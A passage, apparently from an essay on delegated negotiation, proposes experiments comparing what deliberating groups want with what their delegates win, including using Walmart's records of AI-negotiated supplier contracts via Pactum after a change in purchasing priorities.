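This would only imitate undecided values, because the researchers already know which colour counts. A closer test would use a question that people do change their minds about, such as how to divide a donation between wildlife protection and poverty relief. Two groups could send delegates to negotiate over a real sum while one group kept deliberating for several weeks. The researchers would ask the deliberating group's members what they wanted at the start and again at the end, and compare both answers with what their delegate had won.

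Larger stakes are hard to create in a laboratory, but companies already negotiate with AI for real money. Walmart uses agents from Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu. If a company like Walmart changed its purchasing priorities partway through a round of contracts, for example to favour lower emissions over lower prices, researchers could use its records to measure how far the deals made under the old mandate fell short of the new priorities.
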